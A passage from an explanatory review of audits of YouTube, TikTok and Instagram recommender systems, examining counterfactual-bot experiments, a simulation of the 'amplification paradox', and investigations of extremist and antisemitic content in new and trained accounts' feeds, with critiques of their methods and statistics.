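Recommendations may also affect which videos get made. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment". Ranking gives some messages more attention, posters learn what spreads, and the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. Ranked feeds could then do serious damage even if a few weeks of exposure barely changed anyone's beliefs.

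Audits of exposure compare users who all draw on the same catalogue, so they can't detect whether ranking leads creators to make more extreme videos. Suppose it does, and the baseline *B*, *E*(none, *v*) and *E*(*h*, *v*) each rise by two percentage points. People with and without a history would all see more extreme content, but the structural effect and the history effect would stay the same, because each is a difference between two of these figures.

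Chandio and Nithyanand studied creators and viewers together in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether respondents would support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause they believed in. They classed people as "more extreme" if their willingness had risen unusually sharply. They had enough YouTube data for 52 of these people and for 286 whose views had changed little.

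The more extreme group's videos contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance. The 34 channels this group watched most intensively produced videos with 39.8 per cent more angry language than those from a comparison set of 203 channels. But the 34 channels included CNN, MSNBC and Fox, and 70 per cent of them were in YouTube's news and politics category, compared with 34 per cent of the comparison set, which had more entertainment. Much of the difference may therefore be between news and entertainment. The more extreme group's exposure to anger and grievance also fell during the year, which fits poorly with the idea that such videos were radicalising them.

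Chandio and Nithyanand used a Granger test to find out whether creators lead audiences or follow them. The test checks whether past values of one daily series, such as anger in new videos, help predict another, such as anger in the videos people watch, better than the second series' own past does alone. For the more extreme group, anger in new videos predicted anger in viewing about three days later, and anger in viewing also predicted anger in new videos. The researchers interpret this as a feedback loop. For language about power and about outsiders, new videos predicted viewing, but viewing did not predict new videos.

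The test shows which series tends to move first, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other. A war or a court ruling could anger news channels first and their viewers a few days later. The researchers ran 24 tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each. Six were significant, but chance alone would produce about one, and choosing the lags this way raises that number. They did not measure recommendations, so the loop could exist on a site with no recommender.

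More direct evidence for the mechanism Clementson describes comes from outside YouTube. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network, in which ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to post them. The experiments measured intentions on an artificial site, and moral or emotional posts aren't necessarily extreme. Professional YouTubers can also see their own viewing figures, so they may adapt to the ranking much faster than ordinary users, who have to infer what is normal from their feeds.

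## Bots that copy a real viewer and then follow only recommendations

Browsing panels show what people watched on YouTube, but not what they would have watched if they had accepted whatever it recommended. Sock-puppet audits can't compare the puppet's choices with those of a real person. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tries to address both limitations by giving bots the viewing histories of real people.

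### Four bots with the same past

The histories came from Nielsen's desktop panel, which Homa Hosseinmardi had also used for the earlier study of far-right viewing, but from a later period, October 2021 to December 2022. Of the 87,988 panel members, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut stretches of 120 consecutive videos out of these people's records and picked 125 of the stretches for the main experiment. Each run had four bots, all logged in to their own Google accounts:

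1. All four bots watch the first 60 videos of one person's history, in the original order.
2. The control bot then watches the same person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three bots abandon the history and choose 60 videos by rule. One always takes the top up-next recommendation, one picks at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
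4. The researchers compare the political slant of the videos that the four bots watched in the second half.

The team ran this between two and three times per history on average, for a total of 1,304 bot runs. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and covered several months of viewing in two or three days. The team had just over 150 accounts, so it reused them and cleared the watch history between experiments.

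Hosseinmardi and colleagues preferred accounts to cookies partly because a browser crash could erase a history stored only in cookies. They also found that logged-out browsers and accounts differed in how closely the recommendations resembled the watch history. Chandio and colleagues found no such difference, but their test could have missed a modest one.

After 60 videos YouTube has the same record of all four bots, so it has no reason to treat them differently. Whatever separates them afterwards must come from how they choose (or from chance, which is why the team repeated the runs). The researchers call the gap the user's preference:

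preference = slant of the control bot's videos − slant of the rule-following bot's videos

In an invented example, the control bot's videos average +0.15 and the up-next bot's average +0.05. The person's own choices were therefore 0.10 further right than the videos reached by following recommendations alone. A negative gap would mean that the recommendations were further right than the person's choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that only a negative gap would justify blaming the recommender.

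### What counted as far right

The researchers gave each video its channel's score on a left-right scale, which they derived from a numerical map of about 7.5 million channels built partly from Reddit data. The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers labelled videos within one standard deviation of the average as centrist, and those more than two standard deviations to the right (above +0.16) as far right. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with older lists of left- and right-wing channels.

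"Far right" here therefore means far to the right of the average channel. The label doesn't require white supremacy or violence, and some channels above the cutoff may only be strongly partisan. The researchers also left about a fifth of the videos out of the main analysis because they had no score. If those videos came mostly from obscure channels, the experiment could have missed some extremist ones, though the researchers checked this by repeating the analysis with estimated scores.

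Of the 125 histories, 32 came from people who watched almost entirely centrist news. The other 93 came from a far-right group that made up only about 1 per cent of histories. The researchers classed 35 of these as low, 41 as medium and 17 as high, based on how much far-right content the person watched. They used every medium and high history they had, which avoided the shortage of such viewers in volunteer studies.

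### People chose more partisan videos than YouTube recommended

For the centrist histories, all four bots watched fairly non-partisan videos and differed little. In a preprint of the paper, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reported effect sizes below 0.2 for this group, which are small by the usual conventions. For the far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control bot's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers.

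The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts the gap from the make-up of the first 60 videos. These are its main coefficients:

| How the bot chose | Starting gap (95% confidence interval) | Change per centrist video | Change per far-right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top up-next video | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | +0.001 | +0.003 |
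| Random homepage video | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | −0.001 | +0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues present the starting gaps as the main result. They are modest, from a fifth to about three fifths of a standard deviation. As the equation stands, however, they apply to someone with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in their history. For 30 centrist and 30 far-right videos, the coefficients imply gaps of about 0.09 for the top up-next video, 0.14 for a random sidebar video and 0.08 for the homepage, or one to nearly two standard deviations. (This is rough, because the published coefficients have only three decimal places.)

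The researchers conclude from the starting gaps that the homepage is the most moderate source of recommendations and the random sidebar the least. With the mixed history, the order changes and the random sidebar has the largest gap, so the ranking may not hold for the viewers who matter most here.

The gap didn't grow or shrink over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a gradual slide toward extreme content. The team got similar results for far-left viewers. Little changed when they subscribed the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right viewers to each person's three most visited channels. This test matters because subscribers did most of the extremist viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded, although committed viewers may follow many more than three such channels.

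The earlier Nielsen study had found that people who watched a burst of far-right videos, meaning several close together, went on to watch more, but it couldn't show whether the recommender was responsible. In the new experiment, the gap between the person and the rule-following bots widened as the number of far-right videos among the last six before the split rose from two to four. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in taste and that YouTube doesn't suddenly recommend more of the same, but the gap alone can't establish this. If a burst moved the person's own viewing 0.10 to the right and the recommendations 0.04 (invented figures), the gap would widen by 0.06 even though YouTube had also reacted.

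### Compared with what?

The experiment compares a personalised recommender with the user's own choices. It doesn't compare a personalised recommender with a non-personalised one, since no bot followed recommendations without a history. An invented far-right viewer shows how much this matters:

| Measure (all figures invented) | Far-right share |
|---|---|
| Videos the person chooses | 60% |
| Recommendations based on the person's history | 20% |
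| Recommendations from the same starting point without a history | 2% |
| All views on the platform | 0.5% |

As measured by the counterfactual bots, the recommender moderates this person's viewing by 40 points. But the history effect is +18 points, because YouTube recommends ten times as much far-right content to this person as to a newcomer. The structural effect is +1.5 points. A moderating effect therefore doesn't show that personalisation is harmless or that the recommendation graph is neutral.

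Recommendations can also easily be more moderate than a heavy far-right viewer's own choices. Most YouTube videos have nothing to do with the far right, so even a bot that picked videos at random from the whole catalogue would watch a much more moderate mix than that viewer.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that earlier research lacked a measure of what people would have watched without recommendations, but their control bot doesn't supply one either. It replays what people watched on the real YouTube, where they could click on recommendations whenever they liked. If someone always picked the most far-right video on the homepage, all their viewing would come from the recommender, but the experiment would still attribute the gap to preference. The experiment does show that such a person is choosing selectively from what YouTube offers.

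The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems. Figeac and colleagues, whose bots started with no history, argue that assessments that cover only the effects of personalisation may miss what the system shows everyone from the start.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes AI agents whose behaviour stays fixed while the auditors change what the platform can see about them, such as their declared age. Hosseinmardi's bots instead had identical viewing histories at the split and behaved differently afterwards. The newer design should isolate the effect of a user's profile, but not that of a viewing history, because watching videos is part of the behaviour it holds fixed.

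The missing comparison exists for other kinds of content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports an offline test on two datasets that include content warnings, such as those for gore and pornography. One of the datasets comes from the fan-fiction site AO3. Personalised algorithms recommended fewer items with warnings, relative to each user's history, than random or popularity-based lists did. That makes sense if most people avoid such items, since a system that learns their tastes can leave the items out. The result may not hold for the few people who seek them out.

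### How quickly a far-right history faded

In their other experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. They used 44 of the medium and high far-right histories. Some bots watched 30 videos from one of these histories and others watched 120. All of them then watched another 120 videos from a randomly chosen centrist's history.

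Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared between the 30th and the 40th. Bots that had watched 120 videos from far-right users' histories took no longer than bots that had watched 30. The homepage was less partisan at first but changed more slowly. Its average slant became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and the longer history slowed the decline.

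The researchers call this "forgetting", but the word suits the homepage better than the sidebar. When a bot switches to centrist videos, its history changes and so does the video beside which the sidebar appears. In the notation *E*(*h*, *v*), both *h* and *v* have moved. A sidebar that ignored history entirely would have switched at once, so the 30 videos it took suggest that history did matter there for a while. As Hosseinmardi explains to Reissman and Gardiner, in *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, the homepage caters more to a person's preferences, while the sidebar depends more on the current video. (That article's title goes further than the experiment, which measured the slant of videos and not anybody's beliefs.)

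The homepage results also provide some of the missing evidence on personalisation. Bots that kept replaying far-right users' viewing histories got more partisan homepages than bots that had switched to following recommendations. The homepage has no current video to base recommendations on, so the difference must have come from what the bots had watched before. The study therefore found both that the recommender had a moderating effect and that far-right viewing leads to more far-right recommendations.

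Schellingerhout and colleagues had found that conspiracy recommendations mostly stayed above the baseline while accounts watched 15 ordinary videos. The two results are consistent, because 15 videos is half as many as the average homepage needed to become neutral here.

It is harder to say how long a real viewer would take to watch 30 videos. Someone who watches two a week would need more than three months. YouTube might also give old viewing less weight as time passes, not just as the viewer watches more videos, and bots that compress months of viewing into days can't test this. The bots ran in early 2023, so these results don't apply to YouTube before its 2019 changes.

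### A simulated recommender and the "amplification paradox"

The bot audits and the browsing panels still seem to disagree. Haroon and colleagues' bots got more recommendations from problematic channels as they kept following recommendations, while Chen and colleagues found that real viewers rarely reached extremist channels that way. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask how an algorithm could favour extreme content without driving people to watch it. In their simulation, the outcome depends on whether users click according to their own preferences. Manoel Horta Ribeiro also led the 2020 logged-out audit and worked on the counterfactual bots.

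The simulated platform has 600 users, arranged from left to right by their politics, and 600 items on five topics: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. How much a user values an item is called its utility for that user. Centrist items appeal to many users, while far-right items appeal strongly to a few.

The recommender knows nothing about politics. It looks only at who has consumed what, finds the ten users whose records most resemble user *i*'s, and scores each item *j*:

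score(*i*, *j*) = Σ sim(*i*, *k*) × *s*(*k*, *j*) ÷ Σ sim(*i*, *k*)

The sums run over those ten users *k*. sim measures how similar two records are, and *s*(*k*, *j*) is 1 if user *k* has consumed the item and 0 otherwise. If three of ten equally similar users have consumed an item, it scores 0.3. The recommender then offers 20 items that the user hasn't consumed.

The researchers first let all the users build up records by choosing what they liked. They then replaced one user's record at a time with a single item and watched what happened under two rules for picking items. Under the blind rule, the user picked one of the 20 items at random, like a sock puppet. Under the other, the chance of picking an item was proportional to its utility.

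Users who blindly followed recommendations drifted towards the far left and far right wherever they started. For those who began with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 per cent at the first step to about 17 per cent at the twentieth. Users who started in the centre and followed their own tastes rarely saw or chose far-left or far-right items.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues judged whether the recommender amplified a topic by comparing the topic's share of what users consumed with its relative utility, the share they would consume if they chose from the whole catalogue according to taste. Consumption of far-left and far-right items never exceeded their relative utility in any group, so by this definition the recommender "deamplified" them.

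Blind users probably drift because the fans of a niche consume many of the same few items. Once a blind user has clicked on one of these items, the ten most similar users are likely to be fans, whose records contain many more items from the niche. This explanation doesn't depend on politics, and the researchers note that a niche such as Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

### A worked example

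The mechanism is easier to follow in a smaller model with invented numbers. A tenth of the videos in its catalogue are niche. Each video has 20 recommendations beside it. One of them is niche if the video is mainstream, and 12 are if the video is niche. A typical viewer finds a niche video a tenth as appealing as a mainstream one, while an enthusiast finds it ten times as appealing.

After a mainstream video, the typical viewer picks the niche one with a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 19), or about 0.5 per cent. After a niche video, the probability is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 8), or 13 per cent. In the long run, moves into the niche must balance moves out of it, so the niche share of viewing is:

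share = chance of entering ÷ (chance of entering + chance of leaving)

For the typical viewer, that is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 87), or about 0.6 per cent. The same steps give the other rows.

| Viewer | Niche next, after a mainstream video | Niche next, after a niche video | Long-run niche share | Share when choosing from the whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind bot | 5% | 60% | 11% | 10% |
| Typical viewer | 0.5% | 13% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
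| Enthusiast | 34% | 94% | 85% | 53% |

A blind bot that starts on a mainstream video has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a niche video on the first click, 8 per cent on the second, and eventually 11 per cent. An auditor would report a drift towards niche videos. The typical viewer gets the same recommendation lists but watches hardly any niche videos, fewer than they would have found by browsing the catalogue.

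For the enthusiast, by contrast, recommendations raise the niche share of viewing from 53 to 85 per cent. If one viewer in a hundred is an enthusiast, the average niche share across all viewers is still lower with recommendations (1.4 per cent) than without them (1.6 per cent), because recommendations reduce niche viewing for the other 99. A study that measured only the average would find that the recommender reduces niche viewing and would miss the sharp increase for the enthusiast.

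*Auditing the audits* describes something similar in a simulated Twitter, with ranking models trained on data from volunteers. An audit of all users together could conclude that ranking by engagement favoured politicians on the mainstream right. When the researchers split the users by their politics, the ranking favoured whatever agreed with each user.

### How much the simulation reconciles

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation doesn't produce a result like the enthusiast's, seemingly because its recommendations are only weakly personalised. Far-right items make up 12.5 per cent of its catalogue, so a user who starts with one and gets 13 per cent far-right recommendations has a nearly random list. On the real YouTube, Chen and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to other extremist videos, although extremist channels had only about half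 a per cent of views. Recommendations that concentrated could well lead people who already like extreme content to watch more of it.

The explanation is plausible for everyone else. Bots that blindly follow recommendations click on things most people would ignore, so they exaggerate where recommendations lead real viewers. The simulation also fits the finding that much extremist viewing starts from subscriptions or other websites. The researchers suggest that people who can't find what they want through recommendations look elsewhere, though their model doesn't include any other routes.

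But extremist videos were such a small share of recommendations that most viewers in Chen and colleagues' panel had few to turn down. Much of the apparent paradox may therefore come from the bots' viewing histories and seed videos, which were far more political than what most people watch.

In the simulation, users who start in the centre and follow recommendations blindly drift towards both extremes. The counterfactual bots partly test this, because three of every four followed recommendations blindly after the split. Those with centrist histories stayed fairly non-partisan on average over 60 videos. This does not rule out the drift, because movement to the far left and the far right could cancel out in the average.

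Horta Ribeiro and colleagues accept that their model is extremely simple and that they tried only one set of parameters. They compare it to an existence proof, which shows that an explanation can work but not that it is the right one. They also hold each user's tastes fixed, so the simulation can't test whether recommendations change what people want.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on that question with 8,883 American participants. In the first three, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube, choosing from four recommendations after each video. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the list was evenly split. With slanted lists, liberals chose liberal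 videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced lists, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often, but opinions barely changed. The slanted lists had detectable effects on opinions in only one study, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences about the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme changed opinions no more than sequences that didn't. These results are good reason to doubt that one sitting changes many minds, but the sittings averaged only 23 minutes in the first three experiments and the topics were ordinary policy disputes. The recommendations also came from YouTube's API without personalisation, so the experiments didn't test the effect of lists built from a person's own history over months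 or years.

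## TikTok and Instagram feeds on new and trained accounts

TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's Reels show one full-screen video at a time, and the app picks both the first video and the next one after each swipe. Auditors therefore can't choose a starting video the way they do in most YouTube audits. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes TikTok as "an almost purely algorithm-driven platform".

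TikTok and Instagram feeds don't show a list of recommendations beside each video, so outsiders have no recommendation graph to follow, even though the systems may well link videos that the same people watch. Auditors also can't swap one seed video for another, which is how researchers found YouTube's recency bias. In the notation *E*(*h*, *v*), there is no *v* to hold fixed, so auditors can only compare the feeds of users with different histories.

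Mediemyndigheten, Sweden's media authority, says the signals that platforms use to personalise feeds include how long a person watches a clip and whether they stop scrolling to read. A researcher who stops to judge whether a post is extreme may therefore train the feed to show more posts like it.

Unless the user can switch profiling off, the closest thing to a non-personalised feed is what a new account sees in its first minutes. Even then, the app may have the user's age, location and device type, which Mediemyndigheten also lists as signals. The feed soon becomes more personalised, because every video the user watches or skips adds to the account's history.

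A new account used for only a few minutes also provides very little data. Suppose that one in 100 videos shown to newcomers is extreme, and that a newcomer sees 20 videos in the first five minutes (both numbers are invented). About 82 per cent of new accounts would see no extreme videos. For the rest, at least one video in 20, or 5 per cent, would be extreme, so no single account would show the true rate of 1 per cent. A good estimate would need hundreds of new accounts, each used for a few minutes.

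### TikTok accounts with a second interest

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok treats contentious interests when an account also has a harmless one. They ran 68 accounts through proxy servers in the United States, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. The contentious topics were the flat earth, vaccination, climate change and US politics, and the harmless one was cooking.

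Most accounts took one side of a contentious topic. Depending on the topic, "support" meant believing that the earth is flat, defending vaccines, accepting climate change or favouring right-wing politics, and "oppose" meant the opposite view.

Each account first searched TikTok for phrases such as "NASA lies flat earth truth" until it had found 25 videos that matched its topic and side. It watched them in full, liked them and bookmarked them. A day later, it began spending up to an hour a day on the For You feed, for 15 days in most cases. A language model, GPT-4.1, classified each video as matching or not from its description and transcript. In tests on videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and the side at least 90 per cent. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the matching videos and, in the first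 two groups, cooking videos too. It skipped everything else after a second or two.

Pecher and colleagues tracked three kinds of drift. *Preference-aligned drift* is a change in the share of the feed that matches any of the account's interests, including cooking. *Polarisation-topic drift* is a change in the balance between the contentious topic and cooking, and *polarisation-stance drift* is a change in the balance between the two sides of the topic.

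The first 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and 25 contentious ones before opening the feed. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70 per cent of what they saw, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 contentious videos after the third day made little difference.

The next 32 accounts started with contentious videos only, though they still watched and liked any cooking videos that came up. The table shows how many videos on each contentious topic TikTok recommended to them. The last column is the daily average per account, based on eight accounts over 15 days.

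| Topic | Videos recommended to eight accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |

Cooking content gradually took over the feeds of the vaccination and climate accounts, and overtook flat earth content after five days. Politics, by contrast, stayed ahead of cooking throughout, and the two together rose to between 60 and 80 per cent of the feed after the first day.

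In the YouTube experiments, bots often watched little except conspiracy videos, which is a weakness. In this audit the accounts also liked cooking videos, and that one competing interest was enough to displace three of the four contentious topics. But the design favoured cooking. The accounts liked every cooking video they saw and could like vaccine videos only when TikTok offered some, so whichever topic appeared more often received more likes. The audit doesn't show what TikTok would recommend to someone who likes only anti-vaccine videos.

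The totals also hide a difference between believer and sceptic accounts. Accounts that started with videos debunking flat-earth claims got an average of eight videos about the flat earth over the 15 days. If that average is per account, the four accounts that started with flat-earth propaganda must have received about 700 of the 735 videos, or 12 a day each. By contrast, accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos got only about two vaccine videos each over the same period.

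Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains the whole difference between topics, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were used about equally often. TikTok's moderation may have contributed to the difference. While preparing their searches, the researchers found that TikTok blocked some because of their subject, especially those about climate change.

Accounts on one side of US politics mostly got videos from their own side, and the balance didn't shift over time. The four accounts added in January 2026 had watched 25 videos from each side and went on liking both, but about 85 per cent of the partisan videos recommended to them leaned left at the start, and about 90 per cent at the end. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), that is a move from about −0.7 to about −0.8.

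A balanced history can't easily explain such a large tilt at the start, so it looks more like an effect of structure or supply. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may have caused it. The searches for left-leaning videos were all about Donald Trump's failings, and a sitting president attracts a lot of critical coverage.

The audit trained every account, so it gives no figure for *E*(none), the exposure of a user with no recorded interests. The cooking accounts can't fill this gap, because they show how TikTok treats a user with a different interest. The gap hardly matters for climate change, since accounts that had liked 25 climate videos were then shown almost none, and any effect of history must have been tiny. It matters more for politics, because a new user's feed might contain a great deal of politics or very little.

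### Accounts that only watched

Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, had to train accounts before studying the comments shown to those accounts. In a pilot, they had accounts passively watch many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation.

They then switched to a method they call "search-then-watch". Every day for three days, each of 20 accounts searched for five well-known channels on one political side, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watched ten videos from each. A few accounts needed a day or two more. Another five accounts with no history served as controls.

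Yan and Wu checked the training without adding to it by requesting each account's recommendations from TikTok's servers, noting the video IDs and closing the session before anything played. They opened the videos later in a separate browser. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed the check, which required that more than 35 per cent of an account's recommendations be political and that videos from its own side outnumber those from the other.

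| Accounts that passed | Left-leaning videos in feed | Right-leaning videos in feed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trained on left-leaning channels | 45% | 5% |
| Eight trained on right-leaning channels | 6% | 41% |

These averages leave out the accounts that failed, which makes the training look more effective than it was. But even if the failed accounts had received no videos from their own side, the averages would still be about 41 per cent for the left and 33 per cent for the right. Yan and Wu don't give the same breakdown for the five untrained accounts, so the table compares only left-trained and right-trained accounts.

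An audit whose accounts only watch videos may therefore find no personalisation because the training failed. Before a team concludes that a far-right viewing history has no effect on TikTok, it needs to show that TikTok registered the history, as Yan and Wu did with their feed check. This problem may not apply to every platform, since Haroon and colleagues' YouTube bots only watched videos and their homepages still changed a lot.

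Yan and Wu think searching worked because it shows clearly what the user wants. However, the later training also differed from their pilot in the videos watched. The pilot used a random sample from many channels, whereas the trained accounts watched ten videos in a row from each of five famous channels. That could have made the pattern easier to detect even without the searches. Watching also seems to affect the feed. Yan and Wu cite an earlier audit of TikTok in which following an account had the strongest effect, but likes and watching time also mattered.

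The comments were much less personalised than the feed. On 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election, all the accounts saw nearly the same top comments. On some videos, the order differed by the account's political leaning, and on a few of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments higher up.

### Eight invented Swedish voters

In 2026 the Swedish public radio programme P3 Nyheter created eight fake profiles based on typical young voters and followed their feeds on TikTok and Instagram. Lundquist (2026) describes the investigation in *De avslöjade att Tiktoks och Instagrams algoritmer matar unga med extremt innehåll*, an article in a Swedish journalists' magazine. The reporters, Matilda Skarehag and Evelina Galli, scrolled for several hours a day for months, from three places in Sweden. They analysed more than 10,000 posts, partly with an AI tool they had built.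 They report that TikTok showed Nazi posts and posts romanticising violence within minutes, though the profiles had not searched for political content. They also found that the boys' profiles saw much more political content than the girls' profiles.

TikTok objected that the sample was too small to support any conclusions. Skarehag replied that 10,000 posts from eight profiles, collected over a long time, were a very good basis.

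Whether the sample is large enough depends on the claim. Even one profile can show that TikTok recommends Nazi material to someone who hasn't asked for it. Posts in the same feed aren't independent, because each depends on how the profile reacted to earlier ones, so 10,000 posts are weaker evidence of how often this happens than 10,000 independent posts would be. For the difference between boys and girls, the sample is eight profiles, not 10,000 posts. If four were boys, one boy with an unusually political feed could account for much of the gap.

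Lundquist does not say how many of the 10,000 posts were extreme. The description "a large amount" could fit 50 Nazi posts (0.5 per cent) or 2,000 (20 per cent). Lundquist also mentions no comparison profile, such as one that immediately swiped past every political post.

When the posts appeared matters more than how many there were. Posts that appeared within minutes are some evidence of a structural effect, because the profiles had almost no history at that point. After months of scrolling, the profiles were well trained, so their feeds are little evidence of what new users see.

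### Antisemitic videos on new Instagram accounts

The most detailed recent Instagram investigation comes from the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026) describes two new accounts that the group's researchers ran in May 2026. One followed mainstream wellness creators and the other followed fitness creators. Each account had three 45-minute sessions on separate days. The researchers sorted videos into levels from 0 (ordinary self-improvement) to 3 ("coded antisemitism") and 4 (explicit antisemitism, such as translated speeches by Hitler).

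Marks gives some of the results as counts and others as percentages, from which the remaining counts follow:

| | Wellness account | Fitness account |
|---|---|---|
| "Classifiable" videos over three days | 59 | 71 |
| Coded or explicit antisemitism | 19 (32%) | 17 (24%) |
| Explicit antisemitism on day three | 9 of 29 (31%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

All 17 antisemitic videos shown to the fitness account appeared on the third day. On the second day it was shown 21 classifiable videos, none of them antisemitic. The researchers recorded nothing on the first day.

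That empty first day suggests a problem with the percentages. An account that follows fitness creators must have seen some fitness videos in 45 minutes, so the researchers apparently didn't record all the ordinary ones. If so, the percentages are shares of a selected set rather than of everything Instagram recommended. The wellness account's total of 59 videos in 135 minutes is also only about one every two minutes. If the account had seen a new video every 15 seconds, a rate chosen for illustration, it would have seen 540, and the 19 antisemitic videos would be 3.5 per cent of the total instead of 32.

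The coded category is also broad because it includes claims that 9/11 was an inside job and that Covid was a hoax, which some people spread without connecting them to Jews. The counts of explicit videos are more reliable, and nine in 45 minutes is high for an account that follows wellness creators.

Marks argues that the researchers avoided influencing the feed because they interacted only with ordinary self-improvement videos. They recorded links to more conspiratorial videos but did not like, share or save them. But recording a link means stopping on the video, and recognising coded antisemitism may mean watching most of it. If Instagram counts watch time, the researchers could have trained the accounts on the videos they wanted to avoid. The fitness account's feed had no antisemitic videos on the second day and 17 on the third, a pattern one might see if this training built up.

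Yan and Wu's pilot seems to suggest the opposite, since their accounts watched many partisan videos without any clear effect. But they tested TikTok, and their accounts apparently watched every video they opened. A recommender can learn more easily from the contrast when a person swipes past ordinary videos and stops on antisemitic ones.

The two Instagram accounts ended up with similar antisemitic themes and, in several cases, the same videos. Marks takes this as a sign of a deeper failure in the algorithm. The overlap could arise because Instagram shows certain popular videos to many kinds of users, or because the researchers running the two accounts stopped on the same kinds of video. Marks doesn't describe a third account, following cooks or gardeners and handled in the same way, which would have helped to show whether wellness and fitness had anything to do with the result.

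In an earlier report from the same organisation, researchers tracked 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram recommended over 96 hours, according to The Algemeiner's *Instagram Pushes Antisemitic Videos to Hundreds of Millions of Users, Report Finds* (2026). The posts had 5.3 million likes between them, so they clearly reached a lot of people. But the report has no usable total for the posts the researchers saw, so the 100 could be most of them or a tiny part.

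### What a search for "synagogue" returned

*A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*, from the watchdog The Nexus Project (November 2026), describes a test using a new account that followed only Instagram's own account. Researchers searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. They report that in less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic.

The researchers had spent that hour "watching a series of antisemitic Reels", according to a passage from the full report quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*. The feed therefore shows how quickly Instagram responds to a new interest rather than what a newcomer would see.

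The search result is better evidence about new users. The first video Instagram returned for "synagogue" was an AI-generated one of Jews worshipping the Antichrist, and the account had not yet watched anything. Harrison Dupré (2026) repeated the test with words such as "rabbi" and "Judaism" in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*. The top results mixed celebrations of Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. These are only a handful of searches, but they suggest that Instagram offered antisemitic videos to people with no history of watching them.

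The reporter's home feed began to fill with antisemitic posts within 20 minutes. By then, the reporter had tapped on some of these posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, but had not liked any of the posts or followed any of the accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, told Harrison Dupré that the Nexus report contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations.

The Nexus Project blames a policy change in January 2025, when, it says, Meta stopped removing most hateful posts before anyone reported them and stopped demoting posts that its systems flagged as possible violations. This is roughly the reverse of what YouTube did in 2019. The change could have increased extreme content for new and old accounts alike, but the Nexus Project's findings include no measurement from before it.

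Media Matters, an American media watchdog, trained a TikTok account by running four searches for misspellings of white nationalist Nick Fuentes's name and similar phrases, then liking and fully watching the first five results of each. The feed filled "almost immediately" with hateful videos, including Holocaust denial. The researchers recorded only "notable" videos, so the share of the feed that was hateful is unknown.

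That account liked 20 videos. Pecher and colleagues' accounts liked slightly more, 25, before most of their contentious topics faded from the feed. The subjects may explain the difference in results, since Fuentes's fans could be numerous and active enough for TikTok to find plenty of similar videos. Media Matters' feed may also have contained many ordinary videos that nobody recorded.

Another incident shows why these investigations need a comparison account. On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels full of fights, injuries and deaths. Meta apologised and told CBS News that it had fixed an error. A researcher who opened a new account that day to study what Instagram recommends to boxing fans could easily have blamed the interest in boxing for the violent videos. An untrained account run alongside it would have received them too.

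### Academic audits of new accounts

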